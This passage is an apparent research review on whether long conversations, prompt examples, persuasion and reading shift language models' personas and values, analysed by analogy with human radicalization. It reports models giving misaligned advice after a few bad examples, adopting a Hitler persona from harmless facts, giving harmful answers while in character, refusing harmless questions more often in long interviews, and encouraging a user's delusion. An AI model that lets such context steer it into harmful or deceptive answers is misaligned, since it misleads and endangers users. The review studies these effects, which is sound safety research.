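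These correlations are impressive, but they come from a narrower test than they seem to. The experiments also included steering, or directly changing the model's internal activity, and the full formula has an extra term for it. To check their predictions, Bigelow and colleagues held back some steering strengths and fitted the formula to the others. The data used for fitting therefore already showed how behaviour changes with the number of examples. A harder test would be to fit the formula to prompts with up to 30 examples and then predict the behaviour at 100.

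The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual results, so it cannot predict when the model's behavior will shift in a particular conversation. A good fit supports the shape of the curve more than the Bayesian explanation, since a different theory could produce a similar S-shape.

In all these tests, the new question came from the same questionnaire as the examples. A model that gives another psychopathic answer after seeing 100 of them has continued a pattern. Testing whether the shift spreads to other topics, as it does in radicalization, requires questions unrelated to the examples.

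### From narrow examples to unrelated answers

Research on this kind of spread began with retraining. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

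Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, asked whether examples in the prompt can have the same effect without retraining. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families bad examples from one narrow domain, then asked them harmless, unrelated questions. With 16 examples, between 1 and 24 percent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and letting models reason before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

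Afonin and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between a model's training to be safe and its training to follow its context. Consistent with this, the models gave misaligned answers less often when told to put safety first and more often when told to put the context first. This makes a deep change of values less likely, since an instruction could raise or lower the effect while the examples stayed the same. But it does not rule one out, because people's behaviour also depends on what they have just been told to prioritize.

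If examples simply added up as evidence, more of them should produce more misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, varied the number with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found something else. Their table of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions covers examples of risky financial advice and examples of false beliefs:

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
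|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| False beliefs | 3% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 9% | 13% |

The financial examples had their full effect almost at once, then lost most of it as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues tested only one set of examples, so the drop could also come from the particular examples they added or from the length of the prompt. Still, refusals plausibly explain why the formula fails here. The formula allows for only two outcomes, which fits the yes-or-no questionnaires, but a model can also decline to answer an open question. A long run of reckless advice may give it good evidence that something is wrong with the prompt.

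Susceptibility also varies widely between models. In Liu and colleagues' tests with eight financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11 percent of the time and Kimi K2.5 about 2 percent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but they went through only a short screening with 32 answers per condition, which could have missed a true rate of several percent. Still, size alone does not determine susceptibility.

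In some models, misalignment does spread to topics unrelated to the examples. Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical danger, health, crime or vulnerable people. The remaining 35 included questions about wishes and philosophy, and after eight examples of bad financial advice, Gemini still gave misaligned answers to them 29 percent of the time. Of the five features that would make a shift in a model resemble radicalization, these experiments best support spread to unrelated matters.

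Researchers disagree about whether such spread means that the model has taken on a bad persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that it does when a model is retrained, because blocking a persona-related part of the model's activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against this view because their retrained models' harmful answers were concentrated on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, as ordinary generalization would produce.

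Li and colleagues also gave four models eight openly evil answers in the prompt and then 2,000 ordinary user requests. The models' answers scored an average of 17.5 out of 100 for evilness, compared with 27.7 after retraining on insecure code. The prompted models' answers were no worse on requests close to that code. Examples in a prompt and retraining therefore seem to produce different kinds of misalignment, so findings about one may not hold for the other. However, the evil answers in the prompt were already broad, so this test does not show what narrow examples would do.

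### Personas built from harmless facts

In the formula, even a harmless example matters if it is more likely under one persona than another. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested this with individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border or his taste in music. They put up to 32 of these facts into the prompt as first-person questions and answers that did not name him, then asked the model who it was and what it thought about other subjects.

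As the prompt included more facts about Hitler, Llama 3.3 70B became more likely to identify as him, following an S-shaped curve with a crossover near six facts. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted the curve well. The model's other answers also became worse. Its average score for alignment with human values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five main questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona made little difference to answers on subjects such as AI and society. GPT-4.1 and two other models showed the same pattern with different sensitivities. Facts about American presidents also produced personas of those presidents, though less completely.

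Three other sets of examples, which listed German cities, Israeli dishes and old names for birds, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Retraining on the old bird names can make a model write like someone from the 1800s, so this kind of material can create a persona through training, but not through the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out a persona only if the model already knows it well from training and it explains many of the examples at once. Biographical facts about a famous dictator point to such a persona, unlike a list of dishes.

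This explanation fits the Bayesian account, but the team offered it after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if someone used it to correctly predict which new sets of facts would work.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran something close to such a test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using the same method with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an anonymous Athenian chronicler. On average, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the character's identity in 0 percent of its answers after two facts, 25 percent after ten and 50 percent after 32. It adopted the more famous characters 80 to 100 percent of the time and some obscure ones never, which supports the idea that the persona must be familiar. The average can also mislead because several sudden switches at different points look like a gradual rise when averaged.

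A model that answers as Darwin may only be playing a part. In reply to a reader, Berczi and colleagues wrote that personas induced by examples are "largely role-play". The reader had tried a similar experiment, and the model commented that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. The persona can also depend on superficial cues. In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues put formatting tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. The model took on the Hitler persona when the next question was tagged and answered more like its normal self when the question was untagged.

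Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly models hold a character's outdated beliefs. They had the model assert a claim the character would have accepted but that is now known to be false, then told it that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. Even after the team trained the character into the weights with 300 sample answers, Llama defended such claims only 14 percent of the time, often backing down while staying in character. Characters created by the prompt alone were even less committed. A version of Llama with emergent misalignment from retraining defended its false claims 56 percent of the time.

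Examples in a prompt can therefore change a model's answers on many subjects without making it strongly committed to them. A radicalized person would probably hold on to their new views when challenged. The models in these experiments behaved more like actors answering new questions in character, which can still do harm if the character gives dangerous advice.

### Why scripted examples differ from ordinary use

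A deployed assistant may read plenty of bad advice in documents and search results. Liu and colleagues' main experiment tested whether this has the same effect as bad advice in examples. They drew twenty separate sets of eight harmful answers, ten about finance and ten about extreme sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro received each set in two forms, as worked examples that ended with a space for the next answer and as excerpts from documents to consult.

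| Harmful answers about | Shown as examples | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% misaligned | 0.6% misaligned |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% misaligned | 0.8% misaligned |

The advice was worded the same way whether the model saw it as examples or in documents. When someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model that had seen the examples recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the one that had seen the documents suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people. Human raters who did not know which format had produced each answer found the same difference.

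The documents led to misaligned answers when the prompt also told the model to continue their style and attitude. In one test, this instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers for the finance documents from 0 to 68 percent. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so broad misalignment required both harmful content and a cue to continue in the same way. Worked examples provide that cue through their format, unlike ordinary documents. This is good evidence against the idea that a model absorbs the values of whatever it reads, but the documents were short passages of plainly reckless advice, and a long, well-argued essay could have a different effect.

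Liu and colleagues also varied who appeared to have given the harmful answers, which bears on whether a model is bound by its own earlier acts. Some prompts presented the answers as the assistant's own turns in the conversation, and others as the output of a software tool. Without an instruction to continue, neither version had much effect, with at most 5 percent of answers misaligned. With the instruction, the two models behaved differently:

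| Misaligned answers when told to continue | Assistant's own turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 46% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19% | 2% |

Whether the harmful words appeared to be the model's own mattered a great deal for Grok but hardly at all for Gemini. Grok's pattern looks a little like the self-justification of Milgram's volunteers, but the experimenters, not Grok, had written all the answers, and Grok may simply have learned to give less weight to instructions about tool output.

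In ordinary use, the model writes its own earlier answers, and these should usually work against a shift because most of them are evidence for the default persona. Bigelow and colleagues' assumptions imply that each typical answer cancels one that fits the new persona in the formula. Ten out-of-character answers and ninety typical ones would then leave Model A less likely to express the new persona than it was at the start. This calculation overstates the protection, since many everyday answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet, are weak evidence for any persona. But it suggests that in a normal conversation, something else, such as persistent pressure from the user, would have to produce the first out-of-character answers. Those answers could then become evidence for the new persona and lead to more like them.

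The formula also differs from Freedman and Fraser's theory that small steps make the next step easier. The formula depends on the number of examples, not their order, so it predicts the same final behaviour whether a model sees the same requests arranged from mild to extreme or from extreme to mild. Their theory predicts more compliance after the mild start. None of these experiments compared the two orders, and none involved anything resembling a grievance.

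They did not test persistence either, since the examples were still in the context when the model answered. If 144 examples of a ruthless persona have raised Model A's chance of expressing it to 88 percent, the formula predicts that 144 examples of the default persona would bring it back to 2 percent, with no lasting effect from the first set. Bigelow and colleagues could not check this, because all their examples pushed the model in the same direction.

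## Experiments with long conversation, persuasion and reading

Conversation and reading are a better test of what long exposure does during use than worked examples, because they are closer to how people use assistants and less directly prompt a model to continue a pattern. The broadest experiment on them is still the one Geng and colleagues published in November 2025. Other researchers have studied much longer conversations, and some have removed all outside influence by having models talk to themselves.

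### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

In each trial, a model answered a question, completed a long task and then answered the same question again. Two of the tasks were ten-round conversations with a model from another developer, about either a request that raised safety concerns or a moral dilemma. In the first, a debate, each model argued for its own side. In the second, one model tried to change the other's mind with one of five techniques from research on people: offering facts, appealing to the other model's values, describing what most people think or expect, telling stories about those affected, or citing respected figures who agreed.

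The other two tasks involved no attempt to persuade. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words from one of 14 political works, half conservative and half progressive, and summarized the text. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same work and summarized that. Before and after reading or research, it answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control and student debt. In all four tasks, Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by asking what the model would do in a situation or giving it tools to act with.

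| Share of answers that changed (stated belief / behaviour) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% / 40.6% | 24.9% / 40.0% | not tested |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% / 43.3% | 27.2% / 37.8% | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% / 10.1% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 27.2% / 23.3% |
| Research | 1.7% / 9.9% | 10.6% / 14.9% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

The results for individual books differ slightly from this summary, averaging 10.4 percent for GPT-5's stated beliefs and 32.5 percent for Grok 4's behaviour. All three models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

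Conversation changed many more answers than reading did, but the two are hard to compare because the questions were different. GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs far more often than Claude did in conversation, but less often after reading. The models' actions often didn't match their stated beliefs. After hearing facts, GPT-5 changed 73 percent of its stated answers but only 43 percent of its actions, while in debates Claude changed its actions more often than its answers. Doing research changed stated beliefs less than reading did. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents, for copyright reasons, tend to keep short excerpts of web pages instead of the full text.

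Some of GPT-5's many changes were probably moves towards caution, so they did not necessarily make its answers worse. Claude often refused the safety requests, and according to Geng and colleagues, this made it more likely to convince the other model that a request might be harmful.

The debates also give some evidence on whether arguing for a position commits a model to it. GPT-5 argued for its original answer for ten rounds, which should have made it more committed if it were like the volunteers in Milgram's experiments, but it still switched sides in more than half the debates. It switched even more often in persuasion, 61 to 73 percent of the time depending on the technique. Arguing its own case may therefore have made GPT-5 slightly less likely to switch, though Claude showed no such difference.

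### How much of the change is ordinary variation

Geng and colleagues did not subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. There could be many of these in the conversations, because the team deliberately picked safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, and dilemmas on which models took opposite sides. One request asks for a guide to giving public officials tokens of appreciation under an imaginary law that allows it. A model could easily answer such a borderline request differently on two occasions. The selection made sense because the experiment needed two sides to argue, but it means that 54.7 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 changes its position in general.

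The behaviour results from the conversations look the most like noise. Across debate and all five persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed 40 to 44 percent of its actions and Claude 37 to 44 percent, and a statistical test found no effect of technique. Chance alone can produce rates this high when a model's choices are split 70 to 30. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the changes, because longer conversations changed more actions than short ones.

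The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro raise the same suspicion. The model changed 23 to 33 percent of its actions after reading each of the 14 works, whether the author was Karl Marx or Edmund Burke.

For stated beliefs after reading, the ratings from 0 to 100 offer a check that Geng and colleagues did not use. Random variation inflates the shifts measured on this scale, and it would do so after every book, whatever its politics. Averaging their results by type of book gives:

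| Average move away from the original side (points) | Seven conservative works | Seven progressive works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 37.4 | −0.2 |

The models mostly started on the progressive side, so progressive books had little room to move them further. The near-zero averages in the right-hand column suggest that noise added little, although a slight real move towards the original side could be hiding some of it. Grok's 37-point shift after conservative books is far too large to be chance. No similar check is possible for the debates, so the evidence from them is weaker.

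Models' political answers can also change over time without anyone trying to change them. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared models' scores for the same presidential actions on different days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The scores that Gemini and several Claude set-ups gave 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with differences of 0.67 to 0.88 points between these models and other models on any one day.

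*DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how memories about a user affect a model's reasoning, deals with the problem by first measuring how much the reasoning varied when nothing had changed, then reporting only the excess. On one measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivial changes to the prompt added 11 percent to this baseline, an increase that was not statistically significant. Mentioning a major event in the user's life added 78 percent.

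### Why a book changes the answers

Grok's shift after reading could come from the book's arguments about particular policies or from its general outlook. To find out, Geng and colleagues identified the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to a survey question. They then gave the model either the text with those sentences blanked out or only those sentences. These are Grok's results for three conservative works and ten questions:

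| Number of sentences | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by the text without them | 87% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers changed by these sentences alone | 77% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

The complete texts changed 90 percent of the answers, so blanking out the most relevant sentences made almost no difference. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text causes the shift. But the bottom row of the table does not fit that conclusion well, because ten sentences without the rest of the book changed nearly as many answers as the whole text. Either part was enough, perhaps because Grok could infer the rest of the author's politics from a sample. The results for progressive works and for DeepSeek-V3.1 were more erratic. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, so small differences mean little.

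Other evidence suggests that Grok was inferring an outlook. After reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, a work of intellectual history from 1953, it changed 47 percent of its answers to the 51 policy questions. These covered subjects that Kirk could hardly have argued about, such as banning TikTok and insurance for fertility treatment. The change did spread to topics the book does not discuss, but it stayed within politics, and a model that was simply answering in Kirk's voice would show the same change.

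The task may have encouraged this. The models were prompted to summarize parts of the text that "fully capture the spirit of the document". Grok therefore answered the questions just after writing a sympathetic account of the author's views, and its own words were the most recent text in its context. This could explain why these books had such strong effects even though Liu and colleagues found that harmful documents barely affected Gemini unless it was prompted to continue in the documents' style. Asking some models to check the same book for spelling mistakes instead would test this explanation.

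### Assigned characters fade towards the default

A conversation can also run for a long time without anyone trying to steer the model. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, then generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use. Some dialogues were interviews with the character. Others were made up of everyday requests from real users, such as a four-day itinerary for Lyon or a recipe for shortbread.

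The team cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. Dialogues without any character provided the baseline. As the dialogues grew longer, the models' style and knowledge matched their characters less and less, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved closer to the baseline. By the end, a text-mining tool found 41 percent fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from ordinary ones. Larger models stayed in character better, but none did so completely.

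The change made the models safer in one respect, raising their refusals of dangerous questions towards the baseline in both kinds of dialogue. At first, models in character were more willing than the baseline to answer such questions. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, initially responded to a question about killing someone painfully with advice on pressure points, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, however, the models also began to refuse harmless questions more often.

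In these experiments, the model's unusual persona gradually faded over long conversations and its default one returned. If length alone radicalized models, we would expect the opposite. However, the dialogues did not steadily push the model towards extreme views, so they show how a model drifts without such pressure.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found an even steeper decline. In 200 simulated conversations without a countermeasure, the average persona score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. All five tested ways of repeating the instructions slowed the decline. The most effective one targeted the behaviour that had slipped and cut the later rate of decline to about 13 percent of the rate without a countermeasure. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports a similar pattern for values, which models expressed strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, as they adapted to the user.

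An early explanation for such fading was attention decay. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that the model LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. They argued that the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word, gives less weight to the opening instructions as a conversation grows.

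Length alone cannot explain the newer results, and what the conversation is about clearly matters too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster during everyday requests than during interviews, even after accounting for the amount of text. Bigelow and colleagues' formula may explain why. Each ordinary answer about shortbread adds a little evidence for the default persona, while each answer in an interview with Lestat adds evidence for Lestat. Attention decay may still contribute to the fading.

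### Drift that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested the common expectation that small deviations build on one another until a model has gone far off course. The test conversations lasted about eight to ten turns. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points while a user asked for increasingly informal changes. In another, models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals.

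The team measured drift by comparing each model's probabilities for the next word with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. The resulting number, D, is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. They described its path from one turn to the next with this recurrence:

D(next turn) = D(now) + g(D) + noise − effect of any reminder

Here g(D) is the systematic push at the current level of drift. If g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large, the drift settles between the two. To estimate the push, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, a + b·D, to the changes between turns. For Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task without reminders, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049. Leaving out the noise, this gives

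D(next turn) = 15.507 − 0.049 × D(now)

Starting from zero, the first three steps are:

1. 15.507 − 0.049 × 0 = 15.5
2. 15.507 − 0.049 × 15.5 = 14.7
3. 15.507 − 0.049 × 14.7 = 14.8

After that, D stays at about 14.8, so the fitted line shows a jump in a single turn rather than a gradual build-up.

The data are good evidence that drift did not accumulate. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative value of b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays, but the data are poor evidence for such a force. A value near −1 means that the next turn's drift hardly depends on the current one. The same calculation would give a b of about −1 if D varied at random around 14.8 with nothing pulling it back, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one.

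Some of the fits are also unstable. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.444. Taken literally, this means D would swing farther above and below its supposed resting point each turn. The estimates are probably just imprecise, because each conversation had so few turns. Reminders of the goal lowered average drift by 6 to 12 percent in the customer conversations, but in the rewriting task, the estimated plateau for Llama-3.1-70B was slightly higher with reminders than without.

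The study also concerns instructions about format and customers' goals, not values. A model's answers can keep changing while their distance from GPT-4.1 stays constant, so its moral or political positions may still be shifting after D plateaus.

### Models talking to themselves

When two copies of one model talk to each other, nobody with different views is trying to persuade them, so any drift must come from the model, the opening instructions and the text the copies produce. This setup resembles the human experiments on group discussion, in which people who already lean the same way become more extreme.

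Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations between copies of the same model began in similar ways and then moved towards a style typical of that model, the kind of end point that physicists and mathematicians call an attractor. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tended to comment on the conversation itself. These styles appeared again when the researchers repeated selected conversations.

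The copies' opinions did not become steadily more extreme, even though identical copies should be especially prone to group polarization because they agree with each other more than any group of people does. Ko and Geiping had the models rate their position on the topic from 1 to 5 after each turn. When neither copy had to defend a side, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku slightly opposed.

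In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models usually moved towards neutral positions whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept a strong position. Partners also picked up each other's style to different degrees. On a scale where 0 is where a model ends up when talking to a copy of itself and 1 is where its partner ends up when talking to its own copy, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. This kind of influence depends heavily on who the other speaker is.

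The best-known case of a model drifting on its own is what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In 2025, the company reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 in open-ended conversation moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes, emojis and silence. According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90 percent of such conversations. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's report that models that could leave usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but had not reached the spiritual stage.

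In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that training gave Claude a slight leaning towards such subjects, and that two copies amplify it as they respond to each other. If he is right, this is a real example of small steps adding up. Anthropic's researchers were less sure of the cause. When they were asked in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* why the behaviour had become so common in Claude 4, one replied that they had "a lot of uncertainty about this".

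Different models drift toward different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, reports on 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations), uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview, and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached it in the first half of a dialogue and stayed there.

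Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, showed that the result depends heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 5 percent for spiritual behaviour when two copies talked to each other, which suggested that newer training had removed it, but 98 percent when a single copy produced a monologue. In the same monologue test, Opus 4.7 scored 12.5 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 3.5 percent, though other kinds of monologue, including one that offered a menu of topics, could still bring the behaviour out.

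Korpman found that Opus 4.5 was far more spiritual alone, so the tendency probably doesn't depend on two copies encouraging each other. A model can still amplify its own leanings in a monologue, because everything it writes becomes part of its context. The tendency must already have been in the weights, and the format determined whether it appeared. Similarly, a model's moral and political views may seem stable in one kind of long session but still shift in another.

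### Whether small steps add up

Experiments that vary the length of exposure give the most direct evidence on whether its effect is gradual. Geng and colleagues compared conversations of two to ten rounds in which one model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude with facts or personal stories. The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Their behaviour started to change later and kept changing as the conversation went on. Measuring only stated beliefs after a few rounds would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

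To test reading, the team used four works that had already shown an effect and gave the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of each. Longer excerpts from the two conservative works generally changed more answers, while the two progressive works changed answers early or hardly at all. Even the increase with the conservative works may not reflect gradual influence, because a longer excerpt is more likely to contain the few passages that reveal an author's politics. Ten well-chosen sentences were enough to change most of Grok's answers.

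Most of the evidence therefore points to an early shift that levels off. In the clearest slow change, models gradually lose an assigned character and return towards their default persona. The best candidate for real accumulation is persuasion's growing effect on behaviour, but a model has received more arguments by the tenth round than by the second, which may explain the growth. These conversations also did not test Freedman and Fraser's idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one.

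The rewriting task in *Drift No More?* comes closest to such a test. The user first asked for a slightly more conversational tone, then for a personal anecdote, and then for bigger departures from the rules. Drift fluctuated around a steady level as the requests escalated, so the small early requests did not lead to growing drift. But every model received the requests in the same order, so none received the largest one without the smaller ones first.

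## Measurements inside the model during a conversation

The experiments so far judged models by their answers, which can hide a gradual change in internal processing. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record that processing at each turn. Answers alone leave it unclear whether a model that has already drifted is more likely to drift further, as stage theories of radicalization would suggest, but researchers can look for this pattern in the recordings.

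### A direction for the default persona

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to locate the default persona in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A second AI model filtered out answers that did not fit the role. The team then averaged the activations over the remaining answers and, separately, over answers the model gave as its ordinary self.

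The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles. It is a direction in the space of activations. Projecting activations onto it measures how far they lie along that direction, much like measuring how far north a village is, regardless of how far east it is. The projection is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the direction. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (5, 0), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. A higher projection means that the model is more like its default self.

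Lu and colleagues also searched for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying in advance what it should represent. In all three models, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis, and the default assistant sat near one end. When the team pushed the models' activations along the axis away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to obey instructions to play a harmful character.

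The axis seems to predate assistant training. When the team pushed versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet had this training in the same direction, these models described their purpose more often in terms of jobs such as therapist or consultant, and less often in religious terms. Training may therefore have built the assistant partly out of helpful human characters already present in the model. But the axis captures only part of what happens inside a model, since all the differences between roles together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations in ordinary chats.

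### Which conversations move a model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. The tested models mostly stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or discussed whether an AI could be self-aware. Gemma also drifted during some writing tasks, probably because users asked for distinctive creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

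Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept models near the default. Models moved away from it when users asked them to reflect on their own nature, describe what they experience or write in a particular voice, or when users disclosed something painful about themselves. None of these messages needs to argue for an extreme view or describe an injustice, so this drift starts differently from radicalization in most accounts.

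The simulated users were told that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which may have made the drift larger than in normal use. However, the instructions were the same in all four areas, so they do not explain why the models drifted so much further in therapy and philosophy than in coding. The three models were also smaller than the leading ones, and none reasoned before answering.

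### Distance from the default as a risk factor

To test whether drift makes harmful behaviour more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 openings. After each opening, they asked the model harmful questions from a set of 440, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the model was from its default after the opening, the more often it gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmfulness between openings.

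Near the assistant end, models very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from that end, the results depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon was more harmful. Training teaches the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and a model playing another character may or may not keep that habit. Distance from the default is therefore a risk factor, as losing touch with moderate friends is in research on human radicalization. It measures how far the model has moved from a fairly safe default, but not whether the character it has adopted is harmful.

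A model could also pick up bad values without moving far along the axis. For example, an assistant that recommends cruel policies in a calm, professional tone might look normal on this measure. Nobody has reported where Grok 4 would lie on such an axis after reading *The Conservative Mind*. Its answers about policy could have changed a lot while its persona stayed much the same.

The correlation is also weak evidence that drift persists. The instruction to play the role was still in the context when the model received the harmful question, so the instruction could have caused both the distance and the harmful answer.

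### Holding a model near its default

A more direct way to test whether position matters is to control it. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which leaves a model alone while its projection is in the normal range and corrects it when it falls too low. The formula is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. The threshold τ is the lowest projection allowed.

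In the earlier example, v was (0.6, 0.8), h was (5, 0) and the projection was 3. Suppose the threshold is 4:

1. The projection minus the threshold is 3 − 4 = −1.
2. The smaller of −1 and 0 is −1.
3. The new activations are (5, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8).

The new projection is 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 4, which equals the threshold. If the original projection had been 6, the smaller of 2 and 0 would have been 0, so nothing would have changed.

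The team had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character and then ask for something that character would provide. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent.

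This is a large effect for such a simple change, but it leaves many harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts worked 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. A 60 percent cut would bring a success rate of 80 percent down to 32 percent. The team compared many settings on the same kind of prompts and reported the best, so the reported cut may be slightly too large.

Capping also helped in conversations that went wrong more slowly. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from its default persona, told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. This difference is good evidence that Qwen's internal position contributed to the harm,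 but it comes from only a few conversations, and a real user might have changed the subject after the more cautious answers.

### Does drift have momentum?

In a staged process, each step depends on earlier steps as well as on the latest influence. Lu and colleagues report a result that seems to count against this pattern in models. They turned 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next answer. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). When they used the same messages to predict how far the model had moved since its previous answer, the predictions accounted for only 10 percent of the variation (R² of 0.10). They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

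The low figure for movement is weaker evidence of momentum than it seems, because a model with no momentum could also produce a low figure. Such a model might go to 10 on the axis whenever the message is about code and to 4 whenever it is about grief. A message about grief would then predict the model's position perfectly but not its movement, which would be 6 points if the previous message was about code and zero if that message was also about grief.

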